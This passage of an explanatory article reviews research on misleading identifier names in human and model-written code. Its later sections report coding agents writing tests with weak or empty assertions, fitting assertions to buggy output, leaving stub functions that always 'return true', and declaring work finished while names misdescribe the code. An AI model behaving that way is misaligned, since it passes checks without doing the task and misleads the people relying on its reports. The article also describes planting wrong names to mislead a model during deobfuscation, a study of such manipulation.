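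The times weakly support the same conclusion. A reanalysis on the Shape of Code blog, *Experimental method for measuring benefits of identifier naming*, estimates that developers who began with letters were 268 seconds slower if they saw the parameter names first and 342 seconds slower if they saw the local names first. The uncertainty on each figure is more than 100 seconds, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The reanalysis also could not check whether developers got faster with practice, because there was no record of the order in which they read the methods.

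In some methods, the parameter and local variable names gave overlapping information. `substringsBetween` has parameters named `open` and `close` and local variables named `openLen` and `closeLen`, so either set revealed the method's purpose, and developers answered correctly after seeing whichever set came first. If parameter names do influence readers more, misleading ones should also do more harm. Both names that caused the trouble in `replaceChars` were parameters.

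### How a guess turns into a mistake

The wrong answers show how top-down reading can fail. Brooks described this way of reading in 1983, as Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002) recount in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*. Wiedenbeck's experiments later in the 1980s connected recognizing beacons with expertise, and Gellenbeck and Cook showed in 1991 that meaningful procedure and variable names work as beacons. A reader who checks a wrong first guess may not notice the mistake, because much of what the reader finds will fit a false guess as well as a true one. For example, `replaceChars` contains a search, a replacement and a loop, as would a function that replaces text.

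Crosby and colleagues ran experiments that show how much of this recognition rests on names. They gave 45 programmers single lines of code and asked how likely each was to come from a binary search, a method that finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. Two of the lines compute the same thing:

```
m   := (x + y) div 2;
mid := (high + low) div 2;
```

The participants rated the second as more typical of a binary search. The most advanced programmers gave the first an especially low rating, perhaps because they knew that many other programs average two numbers. In a follow-up, 30 programmers had to decide which of three programs a line came from. They did best on the header and the line that returns the result, which both contain `binarysearch`.

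All of these beacons matched what the code did. Readers would presumably be just as quick to see a binary search if `high`, `low` and `mid` appeared in a program that did something else, but Crosby and colleagues did not test this. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), which is mainly about the same weakness in language models, concludes from earlier research on programmers that misleading beacons can cause them to misinterpret code at first.

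Experience may not protect against this. Crosby and colleagues also tracked the eyes of 19 people as they read a binary search program. Novices looked at all parts of it in much the same way, while experienced programmers concentrated on the informative parts. This is efficient when the beacons are accurate, but if one is false, an experienced programmer may skip the line that contradicts it.

Names can even affect how people read a single expression. Programming languages have precedence rules, which determine which operation the computer does first, just as multiplication comes before addition in arithmetic. Shape of Code mentions an experiment with a small sample in which developers relied on the names of the values to decide which operation came first. The following line of C shows how that could go wrong.

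```c
if (flags & mask == 0)
```

Programmers often combine something named `flags` with something named `mask` using `&`, which keeps only the bits set in both. From these names, a reader may expect `flags & mask == 0` to combine the two and then compare the result with zero, but C does the comparison first. If `mask` is 2, then `mask == 0` is false, which C treats as 0, and combining anything with 0 gives 0, so the condition is false whatever `flags` contains. A reader who saw `a & b == 0` instead would have only the precedence rule to go on, and might look it up.

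### Brain activity and linguistic antipatterns

Fakhoury, Ma and Arnaoudova (2018), in *The Effect of Poor Source Code Lexicon and Readability*, tested whether bad names increase mental effort. Fifteen students wore a headband that shines near-infrared light through the forehead and measures the oxygen in the blood behind it, which tends to rise with mental effort. An eye tracker recorded which word they were looking at. Each student searched for a one-line defect in three Java methods of 30 to 40 lines. The researchers had prepared four versions of every method: one clean, one with linguistic antipatterns from the catalogue by Arnaoudova and colleagues, one with poor formatting and structure, and one with both. A follow-up by Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Lexical and Structural Inconsistencies on Developers’ Cognitive Load*, added ten students and reports results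 for all 25.

Average effort was significantly higher on the code with antipatterns than on the clean code (p = 0.005). It was highest when students looked at the words in the antipatterns, but it also rose on the rest of the code, so the confusion seems to have spread. Poor formatting annoyed people but did not measurably increase their effort.

The evidence on errors is much weaker. The table gives the number of defects found. The figures for the ten later students are the difference between the two sets of totals.

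| Version of the code | First 15 students | Ten later students | Average time, all 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 3 min 21 s |
| Linguistic antipatterns | 9 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 5 min 13 s |
| Poor formatting and structure | 7 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 4 min 3 s |
| Both | 4 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 4 min 57 s |

The success rate fell with each added fault among the first fifteen participants, but was exactly 50% in every version among the later ten. The antipatterns may well slow people down, but these figures are weak evidence that they make people miss defects.

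Some of the antipatterns were comments rather than names, and six students reported searching the code for a condition that a comment described but the code lacked. Many of the names did little harm. Two students noticed that `replacementValues` held a single value, worked out from the context what it was, and carried on with little sign of effort. Another student noticed a name of this kind only when the researchers pointed it out, and then realised that he or she had been "thinking of the identifier as multiple values".

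That last student is more like the readers of `replaceChars`, and a headband probably cannot identify such people. It measures mental effort, and someone who has accepted a wrong interpretation of the code may not be making any. In the first study, six students worked on both a clean method and one with both kinds of fault. Four failed on the faulty method, and all four showed *less* effort on it than on the clean one. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that people who do not understand the code never do the mental work that the device detects. They also found that students who believed they had found the defect tended to rate the task as easy, even when they were wrong.

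### Is a misleading name worse than a meaningless one?

Avidan and Feitelson conclude that a misleading name is worse than a single letter, based on `replaceChars` and `abbreviateMiddle`. A good argument for this is that readers who see a letter know they are missing information. In `repeat`, everybody who started with letters read the documentation of an unfamiliar system function, and nobody with the original names did. The letters group answered correctly but hesitantly, and two of the developers said they were 60% and 80% confident. The developers who misread `replaceChars` thought early on that they had understood it. Feitelson mentions a proposed measure of how deceptive code is, the gap between how well people think they understand it and how well they do. On that measure, a misleading name should nearly always score worse than a letter.

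The experiment is less conclusive than the argument. The developers who started with letters saw the original names later, and in `replaceChars` the first set that Avidan revealed was always enough, although both sets contain the troublesome words. Each reveal also prompted them to reconsider, while the developers who had all the names from the start got no such prompt. So the experiment compares seeing the names before reading the code with seeing them afterwards. The results fit the idea that a first guess is hard to dislodge, but they don't show how developers would have done if the names had stayed hidden.

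The samples are also small. Avidan and Feitelson ran no significance test on `replaceChars`, because half of one group's answers were wrong and the times meant little. If four developers read it with names and four with letters, chance alone would put both failures in the group with names 21% of the time. Pooling the two methods gives four failures in eight readings with names and none in eight with letters, which chance would produce about 4% of the time. Even that figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the same few people supplied both sets of readings, and the two methods stood out only after the results were in.

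Half of the six methods in Avidan and Feitelson's study turned out to have problematic names. They did not choose the methods for this, so they take it as a sign that such names are not uncommon. That may be right, but their selection raised the share of bad names, because they had discarded methods whose purpose was easy to guess, and many of those will have had good names.

Fakhoury and colleagues compared antipatterns with ordinary names, so their studies mostly cannot show whether a misleading name is worse than a meaningless one. One case happens to come close. In the clean version of one method, a number was named `v`. The researchers renamed it `currentValues`, which sounds like several numbers. Participants spent more effort on `currentValues` than on any other identifier in that version, while `v` did not rank near the top in the clean version. This is only one variable, and `v`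 is not entirely meaningless, since it hints at "value".

Single-letter names can also mislead. In `indexOfAny`, one parameter accepts any number of texts, which Java marks with three dots after the type. The plural in its original name, `searchStrs`, helps readers see this. When the parameter was named `b`, two of the four developers missed the dots, and the other two noticed them but still treated `b` as a single text.

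The developers with the original names finished `replaceChars` sooner, in 4.5 to 10 minutes against 8 to 12. If a test would expose a wrong guess a minute later, the guess does little harm and the original name might even be the better choice, but saving a few minutes isn't worth a mistake in a program that nobody checks again. One large study of real projects suggests that such mistakes do get through. According to Fakhoury and colleagues, Aghajani and colleagues examined 1,600 releases of Java libraries and 14,000 projects that used them, and found that linguistic antipatterns were associated with a 29% higher likelihood of introducing bugs. A closer look at individual cases did not explain the link, though, so carelessly written libraries might have both bad names and other faults.

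The claim is most plausible for function names, which Avidan and Feitelson hid. A programmer who sees `f(42)` has to open `f` and will then see that it creates missing users, whereas one who sees `get_user(42)` has no reason to look.

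## The names language models choose

### How much people's names vary

Two programmers who name the same thing will usually give it different names. In *How Developers Choose Names*, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021) described small programming problems to 234 students and professional developers and asked them to name the variables, constants and functions in a solution. People tend to borrow words from what they have just read, so the researchers gave many participants the descriptions in Hebrew to make them find the English words themselves.

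The researchers then estimated the chance that two people would choose the same name by squaring the share of people who chose each name and adding the squares. The highest value came from a problem about a mouse in a maze. Of the 35 people who read it in Hebrew, 28 chose the same name for the data structure that describes the maze, and the other seven each chose a name no one else did. The chance is therefore (28/35)² + 7 × (1/35)², or 64.6%. The median across 47 cases was only 6.9%. When 44 people named a constant for the number of shekels a credit-card customer must spend to earn a benefit point, they chose 42 different names.

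Feitelson and colleagues explain this variety with a three-step account of how people form a name. People choose which concepts to include, then a word for each concept, then how to combine the words, though not necessarily consciously or in that order. Another constant in the credit-card problem held the limit of four benefits a month. Nearly everybody included the maximum in the name, but only some mentioned the month. For the benefits themselves, people wrote "benefit", "treat", "gift", "bonus" or "perk". Even if two people agreed on all of this, one could write `max_monthly_benefits` and the other `max_benefits_per_month`.

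Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, repeated the study with real code in place of descriptions. In two experiments, 71 and 45 participants replaced single-letter variable names with names of their own. They agreed no more often than before, with a median chance of agreement of 6.0%. Much of the disagreement arose in the first step. For example, one constant held the points for each correct answer in a quiz, and 95% of the names for it included the idea of a score. But some people attached the score to the question and others to the answer, and only some added that the answer had to be correct.

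This variety would do little harm if people understood each other's names, and in the original study they mostly did. Of 100 people who saw the function `arrangeFilesByName(files)`, 98 agreed that it sorts files, but 69 expected it to return a sorted list and 29 thought it might return nothing. People disagreed more seriously about `pay(hours, rate)`, with 49 thinking it calculates a worker's pay and 36 thinking it transfers the money.

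The name a model chooses can differ from the human original without being worse, so comparing them requires more than checking whether they match.

### Longer names in the usual formats

Language models tend to choose longer names than people do. The cleanest evidence comes from *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), which compared hundreds of thousands of human-written functions with AI versions of the same functions. For Python and Java, it used an existing collection in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early ChatGPT period, had written each function from its description alone and so had to choose the name. GPT-3.5's function names averaged 17.6 characters in Python and 18.4 in Java, compared with 13.7 and 13.8 for the human ones. Its functions were much shorter than the human ones, so function length does not explain the longer names.

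In C, the human names were as long as the models'. Improta and colleagues suggest that C programmers already use descriptive names, leaving the models little room to make them more descriptive. A simpler explanation is that the models had to reuse the human names. The C prompt included the first line of the human function, with its name, and the instructions for OpenAI's model told it to use that line exactly.

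In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had several models solve problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, or rewrite people's solutions to them. In one example, a model renamed the variables `ml` and `mlt` to `max_length` and `current_length`. The models generally used more snake_case and longer function names than the contestants, and most avoided single-letter names and names ending in a digit. But contestants work under time pressure on code that nobody has to maintain, so their names are probably terser than those in ordinary software.

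Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, looked for similar differences in public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They divided projects started in September 2025 into two groups, according to whether a commit message (the short note saved with each set of changes) from September or October contained "ChatGPT", "Claude", "Codex", "Copilot" or "DeepSeek". The table compares the function names in the two groups. In each pair of figures, the projects that mentioned an AI tool come first.

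| Language | Average length in characters | Usual format | Share of names in that format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 16.0 / 13.7 | snake_case | 80.2% / 73.2% |
| Rust | 16.5 / 12.7 | snake_case | 77.9% / 66.0% |
| JavaScript | 13.5 / 12.1 | camelCase | 84.0% / 81.0% |
| TypeScript | 12.8 / 10.5 | camelCase | 74.4% / 60.9% |
| Go | 15.2 / 12.4 | camelCase | 93.8% / 88.6% |
| Java | 14.5 / 11.8 | camelCase | 85.6% / 77.8% |

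Variable and parameter names were also longer in all six languages. Tamura and Tsugawa conclude that the projects that mention AI tools reinforce the format already common in each language rather than moving towards a shared format.

Much of the apparent gain in conformity may come from names having more words. A one-word name such as `run` has no underscore or inner capital, so it counts as neither snake_case nor camelCase, even though it breaks no rule. The projects that mentioned AI tools had fewer one-word function names in every language, by 5 to 13 percentage points, which is about the size of the gaps in the table. The share of names in the wrong format is a better test, and it differs little between the two groups. About 1% of Python function names were in camelCase in the projects that mentioned AI tools, against 3% in the others.

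### Less variety, and why the cause is uncertain

Tamura and Tsugawa also measured how much naming styles vary between projects. They described each project with 27 numbers, such as the average length of its function names and the share of its variables with single-letter names, and used these to calculate the distance between pairs of projects. The average distance fell by about 20%, from 1.389 for Python projects started in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.115 for those started in the third quarter of 2025. Variety also fell among the newest projects in the other five languages, but earlier trends differed. In TypeScript, for example, it had risen for years before it dropped.

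These numbers measure only the form of names, not their meaning, so two projects could use entirely different words and still count as close. It is also unclear from the fall which style projects are moving towards. Some local habits survive. In every language except Rust, projects tended to have more similar naming styles if their owners had worked together or shared collaborators than if the owners were less closely connected.

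The GitHub data suggest that AI tools made names longer and more alike, but they cannot establish it. A commit message may mention ChatGPT because the project is a chatbot, even if ChatGPT wrote none of the code. Most use of AI also probably leaves no such mention. Only 0.8% of new Java projects and 6.1% of new Rust projects had one, so the comparison group must contain a good deal of AI-written code, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than the real effect.

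The difference could also look larger than it is because programmers who mention their AI tools may be unlike those who don't. If they are more experienced, for example, they would probably choose longer names anyway. Feitelson and colleagues found that experienced developers' names were 1.75 characters longer than beginning students' names, which is close to the 2.3-character gap between the two groups of Python projects.

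The fall in variety is hard to interpret because the researchers sorted projects by start date but analysed the code as it stood when they collected it, so some code in the older groups is newer than it seems. Naming habits were also already changing. Xu and colleagues studied more than 20,000 GitHub projects linked to research papers and found that snake_case rose from 40.7% of Python function names in early 2023 to 49.8% in late 2025. They note that some of the trends they observed began before language models were widely used, though they think the models probably sped them up.

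The comparison by Improta and colleagues avoids these problems because both versions of each function started from the same description. It is good evidence that GPT-3.5 tended to use longer names. Together with the GitHub figures, it makes some influence from AI tools plausible, but it does not show how much of the change on GitHub they caused.

### Fitting in with human code

A longer name can mean the same thing as the name a person would choose. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and four smaller models write Python functions from real projects, then compared 1,179 correct solutions line by line with the human versions. Differences in the meaning of names or comments, such as `i` in one version and `index` in the other, were the rarest of five broad kinds, with an average frequency of 7.5%, compared with 73.1% for differences in how the code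 expressed the same step. The five models also resembled one another more than they resembled the human programmers.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the models again received the first line of each function, which fixed the names of the function and its parameters. The models chose only local names, which other programmers see less. The human version was also one programmer's choice, and another would probably have chosen different names.

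Wang and colleagues did find that GPT-4 and two of the smaller models tended to create more intermediate variables than the human programmers. One function splits a version number such as "3.12.1" into its parts. The human version and GPT-4's version looked roughly like this:

```python
def parse_version(s):
    return tuple(int(p) for p in s.split('.'))

def parse_version(s):
    parts = s.split('.')
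    return tuple(int(part) for part in parts)
```

Wang and colleagues count the second version as less concise, but it gives the reader an extra name, which Cates and colleagues' experiment suggests can help in functions harder than this one.

Figures from CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, are less favourable to the models. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, CodeRabbit analysed 470 pull requests with automated tools and found naming inconsistencies nearly twice as often in the 320 labelled as partly AI-written as in the other 150. The company has a commercial interest in such a result. It also counted problems per pull request, so if the AI-assisted pull requests were larger, that alone would raise their counts.

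CodeRabbit's finding could be compatible with the tidy name formats on GitHub. A model can follow Python's conventions but write `customer` in a project that uses `client`, which gives one concept two names. This is especially likely when the model has read only part of the project, but the article does not explain what CodeRabbit counted as an inconsistency.

Coding agents also change existing names. According to *Agentic Refactoring* (2025), a study of how agents restructure code, renaming a variable was their most common operation, at 7.6% of the total. More than a third of all the restructuring took place in commits whose messages did not mention it. Reviewers may therefore find renamed variables in a change described as being about something else.

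### Ratings of model-chosen names

*Understanding before Naming! Enhancing LLM-based Method Name Prediction with Code Summarization* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people rated names chosen by models. Five models suggested names for 50 Java methods and 50 Python functions from public projects, with the original names hidden. Six people with more than five years of software development experience then read the code and rated the original and suggested names, shown in random order, from 1 to 5.

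| Who chose the name | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Original programmers | 3.53 | 3.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.37 | 4.13 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4.20 | 4.03 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 4.18 | 3.82 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 4.07 | 3.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3.70 | 3.70 |

(The results in the paper call the best model GPT-4o, but the description of the experiment identifies it as the smaller GPT-4o-mini.)

All five models chose better names than the original programmers in both Java and Python. GPT-4o-mini's names were the best in the study, but they matched the originals in only 2% of the Java cases and none of the Python cases, so a test that counted only exact matches would have ranked them among the worst.

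The result shows that models can choose good names for finished code, but the comparison favoured them in several ways. Their prompt told them to reflect the function's main purpose, follow the language's conventions, be concise but descriptive, and avoid vague words. The raters scored names on much the same criteria. The original programmers had not seen these criteria, and nobody knows how much thought they gave to each name.

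The raters also saw each function on its own. In a real project, a method called `load` might belong to a class called `Configuration`, and a programmer reading `Configuration.load` would know what was being loaded. A rater who sees only the method will reasonably prefer `loadConfiguration`, even though that name would be repetitive inside the class.

Most importantly, each function was complete when it was named and did not change afterwards. A programmer or coding agent often has to name a function before writing it, and may change what it does later. The ratings do not measure whether models' names stay accurate under those conditions. They are also averages of overall quality, so they could be high even if a few names were seriously misleading.

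### Whether models can rate names

Human ratings are slow to collect, so Liu and colleagues tested whether models could rate the names instead. They compared the models' ratings with the human ones using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two raters put a set of names in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. They calculated it separately for the original names and for each model's names.

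DeepSeek-Reasoner's judgments agreed best with the human ratings, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.90. DeepSeek-Coder was not a good judge, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.67. The usual automatic measures, which count how many words a suggested name shares with the original, had correlations from about −0.1 to 0.5, many close to zero. These weak correlations are unsurprising, because the raters had a low opinion of the original names.

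Model raters that put names in roughly the right order can still misjudge how far apart they are in quality. People rated GPT-4o-mini's Java names 0.84 points above the originals, while the five model raters put the gap at between 1.0 and 1.6 points. DeepSeek-Reasoner may also have favoured its own names. It rated them above GPT-4o-mini's for the Python functions, whereas the human raters and the other four models all rated GPT-4o-mini's higher. One case is weak evidence, but it is a good reason not to let a model be the only judge of names it has chosen.

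### Summarising the code first

People usually work out what a function does before they name it. Liu and colleagues had the models imitate this by writing a one-sentence summary of the code and then choosing a name from the summary alone. The five models rated the names on a larger sample of 200 functions per language.

The summary helped the four weaker models. Qwen2.5 gained the most, rising from 3.30 to 3.62 in Java, and the other three gained between 0.08 and 0.21 points in each language. GPT-4o-mini got slightly worse, falling from 4.02 to 3.94 in Java and from 4.08 to 3.96 in Python. Drops that small could be chance, but a plausible cause is that the second step depends entirely on the summary, so any detail the summary omits or gets wrong is lost.

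One Java method shows how this happens. It returns a class (in Java, a program can load classes while it runs) and loads the class first if necessary. In outline, a Python version would be:

```python
def xxx(name):
    if name not in loaded:
        loaded[name] = load(name)
    return loaded[name]
```

When DeepSeek-Coder named the method directly from the code, it chose `loadOrGetClass`, which covers both cases, as `FindOrCreateUser` does. When it wrote a summary first, it described the method as a getter for a class loader and named it `getClassLoader`. The method does not return a class loader, and the name omits the loading. Other summaries were accurate but too general. For a function that creates a value of a particular type, Qwen2.5-Coder chose `create_ape_value` directly from the code, but chose `process_ape_value` from a summary that used the verb "processes".

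Liu and colleagues then refined the method by prompting the model to write a summary that states the main action, the main object and the result. The model then identifies the function's purpose, its key action and what it acts on before writing the name. With these changes, GPT-4o-mini's average score rose to 4.15 in Java and 4.19 in Python, a little above its scores for naming the code directly. Models again did the rating, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

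Like the three-step account of human naming, the refined method settles the concepts before the words, which seems to help people too. When Feitelson and colleagues taught participants the three steps, two independent judges preferred the resulting names by about two to one. Alpern and colleagues confirmed that the steps help, and found that telling people to use longer, more detailed names does not. If the same is true of models, telling them to decide what a name should convey would probably work better than telling them to make names longer.

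### Evidence on newer models

The studies that examine models' names directly all used older models. Liu and colleagues published in July 2026 but tested models from an earlier generation, and Improta and colleagues measured names from GPT-3.5. Improta and colleagues also tested a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 programming tasks, but they checked that code for defects and security weaknesses and excluded naming rules. Newer models are much better at programming, so they can probably name a finished function at least as well as GPT-4o-mini. But they also work as agents that write and revise whole programs, and a test on isolated functions is weak evidence of how they choose names in that work.

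## How model-written names come to misdescribe the code

A model that can name a finished function well may still leave false names in a program. It may choose a name before writing the code, leave the code unfinished, change the code later without updating the name, or copy a wrong name from existing code. Researchers have studied parts of all four problems, but they have rarely measured how often the name ends up false.

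### Writing the name before the code

Suppose somebody asks a model for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the remaining items in order. The model might write this:

```python
def remove_duplicates_keep_order(items):
    return list(set(items))
```

The name closely paraphrases the request, but the code does only half of it. A Python set keeps one copy of each item and ignores their order. Given "pear", "apple", "pear" and "fig", the function should return pear, apple and fig. It may return them in any order, and the order can change each time the program starts. The mistake is easy to miss, because the standard version of Python turns 1, 2, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 3, so a quick try with small ascending numbers looks fine. (Replacing the second line with `return list(dict.fromkeys(items))` would make the name true.)

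A language model writes its answer from start to finish, basing each small piece on the text before it. Python puts a function's name on the first line, so the model writes the name before the function's body. At that point it has little besides the request to base the name on, so the name tends to describe what the user wanted. People usually type the name first too, but unlike a model that answers in a single pass, they can go back and change it if the code turns out differently.

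This argument is based on how models work, and no experiment seems to have tested it. But a model that has just written the name `keep_order` is also more likely to write code that keeps the order, so writing the name first might prevent more mismatches than it causes. To find out, researchers could have a model write functions in the usual way, hide the names, ask the same model to name the finished code, and check both sets of names against what the functions do.

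The closest evidence is an old study, *Automated Repair of Programs from Large Language Models* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), which gave 113 tasks from the programming site LeetCode to Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Codex failed 67 of them, and 191 of its 335 wrong solutions used an unsuitable algorithm. One task came with the function name `minimumOperations` and asked for the fewest changes that make a list of numbers alternate. Codex's solution stores its results in a list called `dp`, short for dynamic programming, a technique that builds an answer from the answers to smaller problems. For the list 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, the solution returns 3, although two changes are enough.

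Fan and colleagues suspect that other GitHub programs with a function called `minimumOperations`, written for a different task, led Codex to write the wrong algorithm. They list names like `dp` as a symptom of wrong algorithms, but `dp` is accurate here because the code uses dynamic programming. The name that misdescribes the code is `minimumOperations`, which came from the prompt. They did not count such cases or test their explanation.

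Many models now write out some reasoning before the code, so they can settle on a method first and choose a name that fits it. Coding agents can also reread a function and rename it, although they then have to update every call to it. Both should make this kind of mismatch rarer. But planning can also lead a model to choose names even earlier. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) tested a workflow in which a model first listed the functions it would need, with a name and a one-line purpose for each. The model left the code for later steps and never wrote some of it.

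### Unfinished code under a finished name

Mahmud and colleagues had four small models write C++ code for 166 sections of real requirements documents, including those for a password manager and a police case-management system. With an ordinary prompt, 27.8% of the functions were stubs. Most had an empty body. Others only printed something, returned a fixed value, or had a comment such as "in a real implementation" in place of code.

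One function was meant to validate a website's HTML content. The model's written reasoning described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, and suggested libraries for the job, but the function body contained only comments and `return true`. The function would therefore report every page as valid. If it had a name such as `validate_html`, a programmer who saw only the call would have no reason to doubt the result. The antipattern detector by Arnaoudova and colleagues would probably miss this, because the function returns a Boolean, as such a name implies.

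Since the plan gave each function a name and a purpose, nearly every real stub also has a name that doesn't match its behaviour. The 27.8% is probably too high, because an automatic rule sorted the functions and people who checked a sample by hand disagreed with some of its choices. One checker agreed with 65% of the stubs it had flagged, and the other with 82%. A function that only prints a message, for example, may be complete.

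The models were also small enough to run on a laptop, and leading models are far more capable. For three of the four small models, two rounds of repair using the compiler's error messages still cut the share of stubs and missing functions from 28.1% to 16.5%.

### Tests that check less than their names suggest

A test is a function that runs part of a program and checks the result, usually with an assertion, which is a line that fails the test if a condition is false. Test names matter because a test report typically lists each name with "passed" or "failed", and people rarely open a test that passed.

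```python
def test_remove_duplicates_keeps_order():
    result = remove_duplicates_keep_order([3, 1, 3, 2])
    assert result is not None
```

This test passes even though the function loses the order, because the assertion only checks that the function returned something. A model could also run the faulty function, see the result and write `assert result == [1, 2, 3]`. This check looks much stricter, but the right answer is `[3, 1, 2]`, so the test passes with the bug and would fail if someone fixed it.

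*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) cites experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues in which models often wrote assertions that matched what the code did rather than what it should do. The paper also examines 86,156 sets of changes to test files that five coding agents proposed in public GitHub projects up to July 2025, and reports that 80.2% of them had only weak checks or none.

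That figure makes the tests look worse than they are. When an agent edits an existing test file, the changed lines may not include the assertions already there. Among newly created files, the share with a strong check ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex agent to 67% for Anthropic's Claude Code. The definition of a weak check also covers files that only assert that something is true, but `assert is_valid(order)` may be all that a yes-or-no function needs.

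Agents write many weak tests, but people apparently write at least as many. Banik and colleagues had no human-written tests for comparison, whereas three other studies did. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 18,375 pull requests that showed signs of a coding agent with 95,759 that did not, from the same 391 Java projects. Within a project, and for changes of similar size, the odds that newly added tests contained a check were 1.71 times higher when an agent was involved. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) also found more assertions in AI-written tests than in human-written ones. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (2026), an earlier study by Milanese's group, found no meaningful difference in flaws such as empty tests and tests without assertions.

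A test can also have an assertion that is too loose. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4, write tests for 895 complex Java functions in four ways. They then deliberately altered the functions' results and recorded whether an assertion caught the change. Among the tests that ran properly, assertions caught 84% of altered return values and 62.5% of altered error types. When the function returned the right kind of object with the wrong contents, they caught only 53 of 163 cases. Many Java tests assert only that the function throws an `Exception`, so they accept any error. A test like this named `rejectsNegativeAge` would pass even if the function had failed for an unrelated reason.

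The same experiment produced 1,073 tests whose only check was `assertTrue(true)`, which can never fail. All came from Panta, a tool that repeatedly generates and repairs tests, and they made up 30% of its output. They follow a fixed template, so they probably result more from the tool's design than from the models.

In a smaller study, *VibeCheck*, Tabassum and Arefin (2026) had three programming tools running Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tests for 15 student projects. The tests often ran, but weak assertions and missing edge cases were more common than faults that stopped a test from running.

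Agents also write test files for their own use while they work on a task. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that these files contained more print statements than assertions on average, for all five models in the study. A print statement displays a value but cannot make a test fail. Printing values is reasonable if the agent reads the output straight away. But if the agent leaves a test file in the project that contains only print statements, later readers will find a test that passes as long as the code runs.

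Some empty tests are hard to recognise even for a reader who opens them. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild programs from scratch, includes among its warning signs tests that run their check only if a condition is true and otherwise pass silently. It also lists tests that write the expected results file themselves and then compare the output with it.

These studies measured how well tests check the code, and none compared the checks with the tests' names. A test called `test_runs_without_error` may need no assertion to match its name, while a test with a strict assertion may check something other than what its name describes. But a test with a specific name and no assertion is almost certainly misnamed, so agents' work must contain many misnamed tests, as people's does.

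### Code that changes while its name stays

An agent, like a programmer, can make the name `get_user` misleading by adding account creation to the function without renaming it. A misleading name doesn't make any test fail, so the agent runs the tests and reports that it has finished.

Some evidence suggests that agents overlook problems that cause no failures. According to Milanese and colleagues, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested how three agents, including Claude Code, update tests after a code change. The agents repaired tests that failed, but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the new behaviour. Shang and colleagues attribute this to agents' reliance on running the code and responding to errors. A name that has become false is a similar problem, and is even harder to detect by running code or tests.

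Milanese and colleagues' own figures are also consistent with this. Compared with other pull requests of the same size, those with an agent were more likely to add tests but less likely to modify or delete existing ones. However, these figures cover tests rather than names, and the difference may arise because agents receive different tasks.

However, agents often rename things. *Agentic Refactoring* compares the operations agents use to restructure Java code with figures for people from earlier research. Each number is a share of all restructuring operations.

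| Operation | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Rename a parameter | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Rename a method | 4.3% | 4.4% |

Renaming variables and parameters makes up a larger share of agents' refactoring than of people's, while renaming methods makes up about the same share of both. Renaming a variable is easy because it affects only one function, but renaming a method may require changes throughout a project and can break other people's programs. A misleading method name also does more harm than a misleading variable name, because programmers who call the method rely on its name without reading its code.

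These figures do not measure how often agents leave a false name behind, because that would require knowing how many of their changes made a name false. They also do not measure how many renamings corrected a false name, since agents sometimes rename things for consistency, as in one of the study's examples. The figures come from commits that announced some restructuring, but names probably become false more often in commits that add a feature or fix a bug. About 89% of the agents' commits in the wider dataset came from OpenAI's Codex, so other agents may behave differently.

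*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) reports that agents change documentation at a rate of 41.5%, which is high compared with how often people updated comments in earlier studies. But it observed no case of an agent checking documentation against the code. If agents treat names the same way, they will correct the ones they happen to notice and miss the rest.

### Wrong names carried over from existing code

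One false name can produce another. Suppose an agent needs to know whether a user exists and finds `get_user` in the project:

```python
def user_exists(id):
    return get_user(id) is not None
```

The agent's `user_exists` function is wrong because `get_user`, despite its name, creates any user it cannot find. As a result, `user_exists` returns true for every number and adds a new record whenever the user did not exist. The agent would have avoided the mistake by reading the code of `get_user`. Models tend to follow misleading names, and *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* found that neither special prompts nor further training removed the tendency.

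A model may also keep a wrong name while describing the code correctly. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, studied this with scrambled JavaScript. Some website owners scramble their JavaScript to make it harder to copy, since every visitor receives it, and a model can make it readable again. Guzmán Lorenzo planted wrong names in two programs, scrambled the programs and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reconstruct them.

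The first program simulates a network of points that push each other apart. Guzmán Lorenzo had renamed the strength of this push from `repulsion` to `attraction`, and a value that slows the movement from `damping` to `amplification`. The second program finds a route across a grid, and two of its lists had swapped names. The reconstructed code contained wrong names in all eight baseline runs with the simulation and all five with the route finder.

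In 15 of 17 runs with the simulation, the model kept at least one wrong name in the code but correctly described the operation in the same answer. For example, it wrote the name `attraction` beside a comment about the strength of the repulsion force.

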